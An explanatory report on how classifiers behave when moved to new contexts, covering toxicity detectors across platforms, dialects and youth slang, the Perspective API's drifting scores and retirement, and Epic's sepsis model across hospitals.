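| Abusive | 94% |
| Hateful | 62% |
| Racist | 35% |
| Sexist | 26% |
| Normal | 96% |

The overall score, a macro-averaged F1, was 0.90 out of 1. The F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it is high only when both are high, and the macro average gives the toxic and normal classes equal weight. The overall score was high despite the weak results in the table because 72% of the toxic tweets in the test were labeled "abusive", and the classifier caught those easily. A platform whose main problem was sexism would have got a classifier that misses three in four sexist tweets.

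Much of the difference comes from definitions. The annotators of the abusive tweets looked for strongly rude or hurtful language, much as the Wikipedia crowdworkers did. The annotators of the racist and sexist tweets also counted tweets that defend xenophobia or sexism, even when mildly worded. A tweet that politely argues women should not commentate on football may be sexist under that definition without driving anyone out of a conversation. Leaving that tweet unflagged is correct by the standard the classifier learned, but it doesn't help a platform that wants to remove sexism.

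The topics of the training comments also matter. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the Wikipedia comments with an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together, and found that 54% of them concerned Wikipedia's own business, such as deleting articles or citing sources. A classifier trained only on these comments flagged many ordinary tweets, apparently because its examples of harmless text were nearly all about editing. Removing the harmless comments of this kind from the full training set improved every figure in the table, but only by one to five percentage points (the figure for sexist tweets rose from 26% to 30%). Topic was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of racist and sexist abuse in the Wikipedia comments, which gave the classifier too few examples to learn from.

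About fifty of the normal tweets fell under the topic of swear words and insults, and the classifier wrongly flagged roughly three-quarters of them. This hardly affected the 4% false positive rate on Twitter, because such tweets made up only 0.1% of the normal ones. Among teenage friends who swear at each other all day, the same weakness could account for most of the false flags. Fifty tweets are too few to estimate the proportion precisely, but this is the covariate shift from the running example in a real classifier.

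The test also contained a far higher proportion of abuse than a platform does. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of randomly collected tweets are abusive. If 1% are abusive, a classifier with a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 4% has a precision of 19%, which means about four in five of the tweets it flags are not abusive.

### Moves between five collections

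*PEACE* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison, training several classifiers on each of five labelled collections of posts and testing every classifier on all five. One was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on about 1.5 million messages from communities that Reddit had suspended for hateful content. Another was the paper's own classifier, also called PEACE. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores.

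| Trained on | HateBERT, same collection | HateBERT, average of the other four | PEACE, same collection | PEACE, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Reddit and YouTube mixture | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Gab | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Reddit | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Facebook | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

HateBERT's worst score was 0.42, when it was moved from Reddit to Facebook. About 36% of the comments in the Facebook collection are hateful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score about 0.39.

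HateBERT scored 0.71 on the separate Reddit collection when trained on the mixed collection, even though the mixture includes Reddit posts, and 0.88 when trained on the Reddit collection itself. Sheth and colleagues point out that two samples from one platform can differ in date, in the groups that people attack and in who writes the posts. They can also differ in labelling. The mixture's makers combined ten ratings, such as insult and dehumanisation, into a severity score, which Sheth and colleagues converted into labels using a threshold of 0.5. A developer's statement that a model "was trained on Reddit" is therefore a weak assurance even to a buyer who wants to use it on Reddit.

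PEACE is designed to find signals of hate that stay the same everywhere. It uses two components that other researchers had trained, one to recognise sentiment and the other to recognise aggression. These pick out the words that matter most for each, and the hate detector then gives those words more weight. Averaged over all twenty moves, PEACE scored 0.70 and HateBERT scored 0.64. This gain closes only about a quarter of the gap to HateBERT's average of 0.88 on familiar data.

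Sheth and colleagues justify the design by arguing that causal cues "are immune to distribution shifts", and they treat sentiment and aggression as such cues. But in their error analysis, PEACE made more mistakes on insinuation than on open calls for violence, because implicit hate often contains no aggressive words. They suggest that strict moderation pushes users towards subtle forms such as sarcasm. If so, a classifier moved from a lenient platform to a strict one will encounter more of the hate it is worst at detecting. Friendly insults between teenagers are aggressive in wording but not hateful, so extra attention to aggression could make a classifier more likely to wrongly flag them. The experiments did not include such a case.

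### Footballers and members of parliament

When both the platform and the labels change, it is hard to know which caused a drop in performance. Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2024) kept both constant in *DoDo Learning*, using only Twitter data and one set of four labels (positive, neutral, critical and abusive). They collected 28,000 tweets addressed to four groups of public figures in Britain: male and female footballers, and male and female members of parliament. They then fine-tuned a language model on tweets to some groups and tested it on tweets to others.

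Models scored lower when moved between sport and politics. A model trained on tweets to footballers scored 0.65 on footballers and 0.58 on politicians, and one trained on tweets to politicians scored 0.68 on politicians and 0.56 on footballers. Moving between men and women made little difference. A model trained on tweets to men scored 0.72 on both sexes, and one trained on tweets to women scored 0.72 on women and 0.69 on men. People who write to politicians send longer tweets and argue about policy, whoever the politician is. They are also abusive far more often. In the random samples, 12–13% of tweets to politicians were abusive, against 3% for male footballers and 1% for female ones.

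Crowdworkers labelled most of the football tweets, while a small trained team labelled the political ones. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.50 for football and 0.67 for politics. Part of the drop between sport and politics may therefore come from the change of annotators. Within each field, the same kind of annotators labelled the data for men and women, which would help to explain why classifiers transferred well between the two.

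Two findings are encouraging for deployers. Models improved noticeably after further training on just 125 tweets from the new group, and all but one gained little from more than 500. Models also transferred better between collections that shared a larger fraction of their combined vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.7. A deployer can measure this overlap before paying for any labels. However, the correlation is based on only twelve transfers within one platform, and measuring overlap doesn't detect words that have different meanings in the two collections.

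The four groups in this study receive the tweets, whereas the adults and teenagers in the running example differ as writers. A change of writers raises a separate problem, which researchers have studied most closely for African American English.

### African American English and reclaimed slurs

The standard training datasets of the late 2010s linked African American English with abuse. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) lists words and two-word phrases common in tweets in the dialect and strongly correlated with labels such as "hate" and "offensive". Many are swear words or slurs that Black speakers use among themselves without hostile intent. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate the words with abuse, whoever uses them.

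Maarten Sap and colleagues examined the source of the labels in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, cite that work as evidence that classifiers wrongly flag Black users more often and that annotators' bias against African American English is a likely cause. They also cite later research that found profanity and word choice contributed more than the dialect's grammar.

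This is only partly a portability problem. Black users were on Twitter when researchers collected the tweets, so the classifier was already unfair in the context it was designed for. Moving it to a platform where more users speak the dialect can still increase the harm, because the same error rate affects more people.

Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, audited a model that the company used to score tweets for "marginal" abuse, meaning content that broke no rule but might still harm someone. Twitter left high-scoring tweets up but stopped recommending them to people who did not already follow the author, so a false positive reduced the author's potential audience. Without guessing anyone's race or dialect, the auditors compared the model's decisions with human labels, trained a second, simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was a false positive, and read the 350 words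 that pointed most strongly to one. The list included identity terms (such as "gay", "muslim" and "deaf"), slurs reclaimed by the groups they insult, words used to object to abuse (such as "racist"), and swear words with only a grammatical function, as in "I saw his ass at the store yesterday".

The auditors tried to fix this by adding about 46,000 randomly chosen, mostly harmless tweets that contained the problem words and retraining the model. To measure the effect, they estimated for each word how often the model scored an abusive tweet without the word higher than a harmless tweet with it. The difference between the best and worst words on this measure shrank from 0.317 to 0.264. Results improved for some words and got worse for others, and the team could not find out why. Overall accuracy fell very slightly.

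The audit may well understate the problem. It counted a flag as false only when most of five annotators had judged the tweet harmless, so if the annotators mistook a reclaimed slur for abuse, the model's flag counted as correct. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations are probably biased too, and suggest checking how reclaimed speech and African American English were labeled.

Later work indicates that the problem persists but does not show how large it now is. Dees (2025), in *Language, Identity, and Bias*, examines African American English in hate speech detection and still finds that the make-up of the training data and linguistic bias shape the results. *Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender-queer dialect bias* extends the question from small classifiers to language models, using a test set built from 109 templates of non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ+ slurs.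 According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), automated moderation does not capture communities' attitudes to reclaimed language, which are themselves mixed. These mixed attitudes make the problem harder to fix, because if some members of a group accept a word and others are hurt by it, no single label is correct for the whole group, and recruiting annotators from the group will reproduce the disagreement.

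### Who labels teenagers' messages

Young users also have their own vocabulary, and adults usually label the messages. In *Hateful Messages*, Fillies, Peikert and Paschke (2023) published 88,395 English messages from a chat room on Discord, a platform popular with young people. Their five annotators were aged 21 to 58, and four were native speakers of German and one of Albanian.

The annotators labelled 5,671 messages (6.4%) as hateful. Of these, 58% went into a residual category for insults and hurtful remarks outside the specific types, such as dehumanisation or calls for violence. Any friendly insults that the annotators mistook for real abuse would be in this category. They also set aside 5,689 messages, slightly more than they labelled hateful, as impossible to understand or classify, in some cases because the messages consisted of emojis.

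Researchers can use the collection to study how young people write, but not to measure how much they abuse each other. The researchers chose the room partly because it contained many derogatory terms. One user, of unknown age, wrote 44% of the hateful messages. Only about thirty of the 249 users gave an age, and nine of those said they were between 14 and 17. Fillies and colleagues also had no matching adult chat room for comparison, and they name that comparison as the next step.

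Two of the same researchers, Fillies and Paschke (2025), then tested classifiers directly in *Youth language and emerging slurs*. They developed a method for finding new hateful phrases in young people's language and built three test sets. One contained the new slurs, one contained established slurs, and one was for detecting overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it performs poorly on other data. They ran three research classifiers and one commercial classifier on these sets and summarised the results in what they call a Youth Language Bias Score.

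The comparison between old and new slurs is valuable because it distinguishes classifiers that are poor at detecting hate in general from those that miss only their users' newer vocabulary. Fillies and Paschke conclude that adolescent language influences how classifiers perform. They also fine-tuned a classifier for online youth language, which they describe as the first of its kind. The overfitting test is important here because a model could appear to have learned youth slang when it merely flags every sentence containing one of the new words. The study covers only slurs in hateful messages, so it doesn't show how classifiers handle a slur used as a joke between friends.

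### One hundred expressions

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) studied a younger group in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, and the first author was at middle school herself. They collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos. Then they asked 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models what each expression means, how its meaning varies with the setting, and whether it could be harmful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

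| Question | Children | Parents | Moderators | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 98.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 64.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Variation with context | 96.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| Possible harm | 92.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 42.3 | 36.2 | 32.5 |

Newer models have replaced all four, so the four right-hand columns are now mostly of historical interest. The columns for parents and moderators are still relevant. The moderators had experience of platforms for young people, yet they recognised the possible harm in fewer than four out of ten expressions. This weakens the common argument that a person will review the difficult cases, because a teenager who appeals against a flag may get a reviewer who understands the post no better than the classifier did.

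The children's scores need some discounting because Mehta and Giunchiglia marked the models against interpretations that young users had validated, and the 24 children who took the test appear to be the same ones who took part in the focus groups on meaning. To some extent, then, the children had helped set the answers they were tested on. A different list of 100 expressions could also easily shift any middling score by five points or so, which is enough to reorder the models. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the gap of about 50 points between the children and everyone else on harm.

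The models recognised between 66% and 76% of direct risks but only 38% to 49% of masked ones, such as the question "is it acoustic", which plays on "autistic". The phrase "let him cook" can praise a skilled player or mock a bad one. If nine uses in ten are praise, a classifier that reads only those three words must still give all ten the same score. At any threshold, it will either flag the nine harmless posts along with the cruel one or miss the cruel one. More training on the phrase alone cannot help, because the classifier needs the rest of the conversation or some information about who is speaking to whom.

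Mehta and Giunchiglia tested whether people and models understand phrases, which is a different task from moderating real posts. A model might score badly on an isolated phrase but do better with the whole exchange, or define a phrase correctly but miss it in a busy chat. Mehta and Giunchiglia also report a 23% higher false positive rate for expressions common among minority youth, but they give no test set or counts for the figure and cite earlier research beside it, so it is weak evidence.

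### Remarks that only the young find hurtful

In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "youth-toxicity", their term for language that young people perceive as toxic and adults do not. They focused on young Chinese people and built the first Chinese collection of such language.

This is a pure case of concept shift, because the text stays the same and the correct label depends on whose judgment counts. A classifier that reproduced adult judgments perfectly would flag none of these remarks. The young people's judgments were associated with features of the text and its context, including who said it. When Li and colleagues gave existing detection methods this information, accuracy improved significantly overall. The result supports the point about "let him cook" that a text-only classifier lacks, among other things, information about the speaker, which a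 platform often has.

The study covers young people from only one country. It also cannot show how often classifiers flag harmless banter, because it examines remarks that young people find hurtful.

### Who bears each error

Flagging harmless banter hurts the person who wrote it, while missing real abuse hurts the person it targets. If the pattern from the dialect research carries over, teenagers who speak a minority dialect will be wrongly flagged most often. In the running example, with a false positive rate of 25%, the classifier wrongly flags 245 of every 1,000 teenage posts and misses only 4 toxic ones. False flags are the bigger problem by count, but one of the four missed posts might be a serious "kys", short for "kill yourself".

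The platform will probably hear more about posts removed by mistake than about abuse the classifier missed. A teenager whose post disappears can complain. Targets have to report the abuse, and 76% of the children in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study said they were reluctant to discuss worrying online encounters with their parents. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to which error is more common.

Research on young users, by contrast, mostly points to abuse that a classifier is likely to miss, such as new slurs, masked insults and remarks that adults think harmless. The fear that a classifier will get teenagers punished for joking is reasonable, but it rests mainly on indirect evidence, such as the harmless swearing that the Wikipedia classifier flagged and the false positives in Twitter's audit. None of these studies measured how often a classifier flags insults that teenagers themselves consider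 friendly in a large sample of their ordinary conversation, so there is no measured rate to compare with the invented 25%.

Such a count would also go out of date. Mehta and Giunchiglia estimated that two or three new meanings appear each month, and the parents they tested understood only 31% of the expressions that were less than three months old. *Hatevolution*, by Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, evaluated 20 language models on evolving hate speech and found that the results did not match those of fixed tests. A good score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on current posts. The Discord messages date from 2021 and 2022, and the 100 expressions from 2025 or earlier, so a deployer who used either to test a classifier today would be testing it on slang that some speakers have already dropped.

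## One toxicity score used for many purposes

A model's scores can mislead, even on familiar text, if people use them for a new purpose. The best-documented case is the Perspective API (application programming interface), a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A website's software could send it a comment and receive a toxicity score. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017 to help moderators find comments that needed review. Lucy Vasserman, who led its engineering, says in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that her team was thinking about people talking to each other. By 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day. Researchers also used its scores to study politicians, clean the training data of language models and grade those models' output. The service is due to close on 31 December 2026.

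### What the score meant

Perspective returned a number between 0 and 1 for each of six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Most researchers used only the toxicity score. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and was likely to drive people out of the discussion. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators' instructions required only one of the two. Annotators could therefore count "that's a bloody stupid idea and I love it" as toxic for its rudeness, even if nobody would leave over it. As a result, the classifier learned a broader category than the definition its users read.

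It is also doubtful that toxic comments generally drive people away, since a comment that makes one reader leave can draw another in. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and research on Twitter in which toxic conversations drew more replies.

The score was also easy to misread as a probability. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised it to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the comments with a score of 0.7 were toxic in such a dataset. If a platform differed only in its proportion of toxic comments (label shift), that share would be about 21% where 10% of comments are toxic, and about 2% where 1% are. The figures for a real platform could differ, but there is no reason to expect 70%.

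*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten people would find the comment toxic. That share depends on the comment and its readers, but the normalised score also depends on an assumed mix of comments. A moderator can mostly ignore this difference by sorting comments by score and adjusting the threshold until the queue looks right, but a researcher cannot ignore it when reporting the share of posts above 0.7 as the prevalence of toxicity.

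### From flagging comments to measuring incivility

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Grading language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

One author sorted the papers by hand. A language model was used as a check, and its categories matched the author's about 80% of the time, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain. But well over half the papers used Perspective as a tool.

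Political scientists used Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) applied what they call a validated classifier to 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list this study among those that treat the score as a measure of incivility without discussing how toxicity and incivility differ.

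They also report a direct test by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of political incivility. Even at the best threshold, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) was only 0.33. A classifier scores 0.33 if a third of its flags are correct and it finds a third of the uncivil tweets, or if it finds 80% of them but only 21% of its flags are correct. F1 also depends on the base rate. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also score 0.33.

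A trend measured by a classifier with a poor F1 score can still be real. If the classifier's true and false positive rates stay constant, it flags a larger share of text when incivility rises. But the trend can be misleading if the style of incivility changes. If politicians replace sarcasm with swearing, the score goes up even though they are no less civil than before.

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested whether average scores are reliable. Pairs of students rated 219 excerpts from 51 transcripts of three American news programmes, on a scale from 1 (most civil) to 10. The students rated PBS the most civil, MSNBC about a point worse, and Fox two points worse than MSNBC. Perspective also rated Fox the least civil, but it scored PBS as significantly less civil than MSNBC. It failed to detect MSNBC's sarcasm, giving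 0.12 to a passage mocking the White House that the students rated 7.5. It also gave higher scores to text containing words that are common in news, including "Black", "gay" and "Muslim".

The same results are much better for Perspective's original purpose. Only one of the excerpts that the students considered civil or borderline scored above 0.5, so a moderator would have wasted little time on false alarms. But an average also depends on differences among low scores, and in Perspective's case those differences did not match those in the students' ratings. The owner of the teenagers' platform would run the same risk by averaging the classifier's scores to rank chat rooms by civility, even if it flagged individual posts well.

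The severity of the mismatch depends on how a study defines incivility. Hartmann and colleagues also criticise *Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021), but that paper defines incivility by disrespectful tone and word choice, such as insults and profanity, which is close to what Perspective detects. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) calls toxicity a proxy and suggests that future research measure incivility directly.

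Perspective can do considerably better when a study uses it to measure toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. For *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), crowdworkers labelled random tweets using that definition. The researchers chose a threshold using 600 of the tweets and got an F1 of 0.63 on the rest. The comparison with 0.33 is rough because the base rates may differ, but it supports using labels that match what Perspective measures and choosing the threshold on data from the setting where the score will be used.

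### Retraining without notice

Moderators benefit when a provider retrains a classifier on new slang, but researchers who compare measurements over time need the classifier to stay the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update, and users could not use an earlier version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings. Researchers give these to a language model and use Perspective to score how it completes them. The openings had scores from 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023. The number of openings that scored above 0.5, the threshold for toxic, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall, and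 Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts give 46%.

Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The newer scores may well be more accurate, but a researcher who compares them with old ones can mistake a change in the classifier for a change in the text.

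This happened in HELM, a benchmark that ranked 37 language models. Its organisers scored each model's output when they added the model and kept that score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved output in April 2023, 13 models got a different result on the main toxicity measure, and there were 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic, although its output was the same. The ranks of the least toxic models barely changed, so a buyer who wanted the least toxic model would have lost little by trusting the old ranking.

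### When the filter also gives the grade

Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. She warned Tech Brew that developers can easily filter too much. People harass certain groups so often online that removing toxic text can also remove much of the ordinary discussion of those groups.

If the developer then grades the model with the same classifier, the grade cannot show what the classifier gets wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 sentences a model writes are abusive. The classifier catches the ten that are crude and misses the 40 that are politely worded. The developer filters the training data with this classifier and trains a new model, which writes one crude abusive sentence and 40 politely worded ones per 1,000. Toxicity has fallen by 18%, from 50 sentences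 to 41, but the classifier's scores show a fall of 90%, from ten to one.

Wrong flags go unnoticed in the same way. If the classifier flags harmless African American English, the filter removes it and the new model rarely writes it. The model then gets a better toxicity grade, even though it may be worse at understanding and serving people who speak the dialect.

RealToxicityPrompts selected its sentences by Perspective score, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Perspective therefore helped select the prompts as well as score the models' responses. Some researchers also used Perspective's labels to train models to avoid toxicity, then evaluated those models with Perspective.

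Hartmann and colleagues trace this circularity through published methods but acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. It is unknown how much the circularity distorted any particular model's grades. A developer could find out by asking people to label a sample of the model's output, including sentences that scored low.

### What Jigsaw published

Much of this criticism was possible only because Jigsaw was unusually open for a commercial provider. It published model cards (summaries of a model's tests and limits), large labelled datasets and guidance on thresholds. Its researchers reported in 2018 that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce such errors. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a Jigsaw study, investigated how annotators' identities affect their labels. However, Jigsaw did not document who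 had annotated Perspective's training data, so outsiders could measure a bias but not trace its cause. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the long list of known faults is not evidence that Perspective was worse than closed competitors, which nobody could inspect as closely.

Perspective did very well in its published tests. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites AUCs in English of 0.97 to 0.99 overall and 0.96 to 1.0 for individual identity terms, and takes the identity-term results as a sign that Perspective is unbiased. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the random tweets in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Perspective's AUC was only 0.86.

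Bias can also leave an AUC unchanged. Suppose every sentence containing "Muslim" scored 0.2 too high. Those sentences would stay in the same order relative to each other, so an AUC calculated for that term alone would not change. But more of the harmless ones would exceed the threshold.

Jigsaw's bias tests put identity terms from a list into ready-made sentences, so they could find problems only with those terms. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, looked for other problem words in 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. They picked out words typical of each country's high-scoring tweets, put them into 33 test sentences and asked local people how offensive the words were. In India, a group of words including "muslim" and "hindu" raised the scores, although local raters found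 it no more offensive than a group that hardly affected the scores.

The differences are starker in their individual examples, where "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. An English sentence that opened with an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, but 0.97 with the equivalent English insult. A moderator in India who relied on the score would have missed the Hindi insult and might have removed a harmless remark about Tamils. Comparing scores between languages is also risky, since Nogara, Pierri and Cresci (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective scored German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages, even when they compared translations.

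Despite these faults, Perspective may have been the best tool available to many platforms. Hartmann and colleagues cite an evaluation by Tonneau and colleagues (2025) on a representative day of Twitter posts, in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed academic models. That is a good reason for a short-staffed forum to have used it to decide which comments a moderator should read first, but a much weaker reason to treat its scores as measurements of toxicity.

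### After the closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Researchers were still publishing work that used the tool this year. For example, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to score political posts from the 2024 US presidential election. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to rerun such an analysis or score new texts with the tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare a new classifier with the old one on those texts.

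Vendors have an interest in making the switch look simple. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* advertises a "drop-in replacement" that offers the same toxicity categories through OpenAI's moderation service. But categories with the same name may be defined differently, and a threshold tuned to Perspective's scores has no particular meaning for another model's scores.

Hartmann and colleagues found that none of the main alternatives comes with both a statement of what it measures and a fixed version that users can cite. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so shares Jigsaw's construct, although its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's service has thirteen fixed categories, but the model can change while its name stays the same, much as Perspective's did. Other classifiers apply a written policy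 supplied by the user, so the user has to define the construct and keep a record of it.

Some forums already use general language models. In a support thread for the forum software Discourse, *API Perspective de Google Discourse*, one participant says that customers use a language-model tool they can adapt to each community. A forum operator replies that the model they tried is no longer good enough for their community, and that Perspective is essentially their only tool against toxic content.

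Researchers can be more explicit about how they score incivility. The current version of *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to score politicians' tweets from 0 to 3, and it gives the run date, the exact model version and the written rubric. The rubric separates swearing for emphasis from swearing at someone, and counts sarcasm as uncivil when it makes a direct attack. It therefore covers the kind of sarcasm that Perspective missed on MSNBC, though only a comparison with human coders can show how well the model follows it. The paper also finds rising incivility, which makes the trend reported by Frimer and colleagues more credible.

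Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will remain in use after the service ends. In *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (2024), human coders applied it to tweets about protests in Argentina and Chile to create labels for testing language models. The tweets had been sampled taking Perspective scores into account. A model that does well on this benchmark can reproduce judgments of toxicity, but a political scientist who wants to measure incivility still needs a separate test.

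## Medical models moved to new hospitals

Moving a medical model to a new hospital can change how accurate it is, or which patients it is accurate for. Hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, when staff order tests, how they record diagnoses and what they do after an alert. Any of these differences can affect the model, even though whether a patient has sepsis ought to have the same answer in every hospital. That consistency makes medicine look like an easier field in which to reuse a model than toxicity detection, where people can disagree about whether an insult is toxic.

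### The original Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. More than half of US hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

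Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC here is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, so random scores would give 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, and 843 of these were correct. Its true positive rate was therefore 33% and its precision 12%. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

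The hospital and the definition of sepsis changed together, so it's unclear from the 2021 result how much of the drop in AUC was due to either. Singh points to the definition in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh says this measured something less useful, though he doesn't say Epic miscalculated. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after the clinician had acted.

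A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients kept the hospital and the model the same and changed only which scores counted. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers suspect the model was picking up clinicians' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. If so, the model would depend heavily on local habits, because its score would rise early only where doctors already act early.

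A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network gives better evidence that the site matters. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. A higher base rate alone can't explain this, because pure label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. The model's data on patients with sepsis, or on those without it, must also have differed between hospitals. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick people.

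### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

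| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The original's worst fault therefore seems largely fixed, and this finding is more convincing because Wong and Singh, who exposed the fault, worked on both studies.

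The thresholds did not transfer between hospitals, even though each hospital had tuned the model to its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The same software is also less useful at a hospital with a slow laboratory. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how fast they produce one. For this reason, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis encounters at Michigan but only 10% at Emory.

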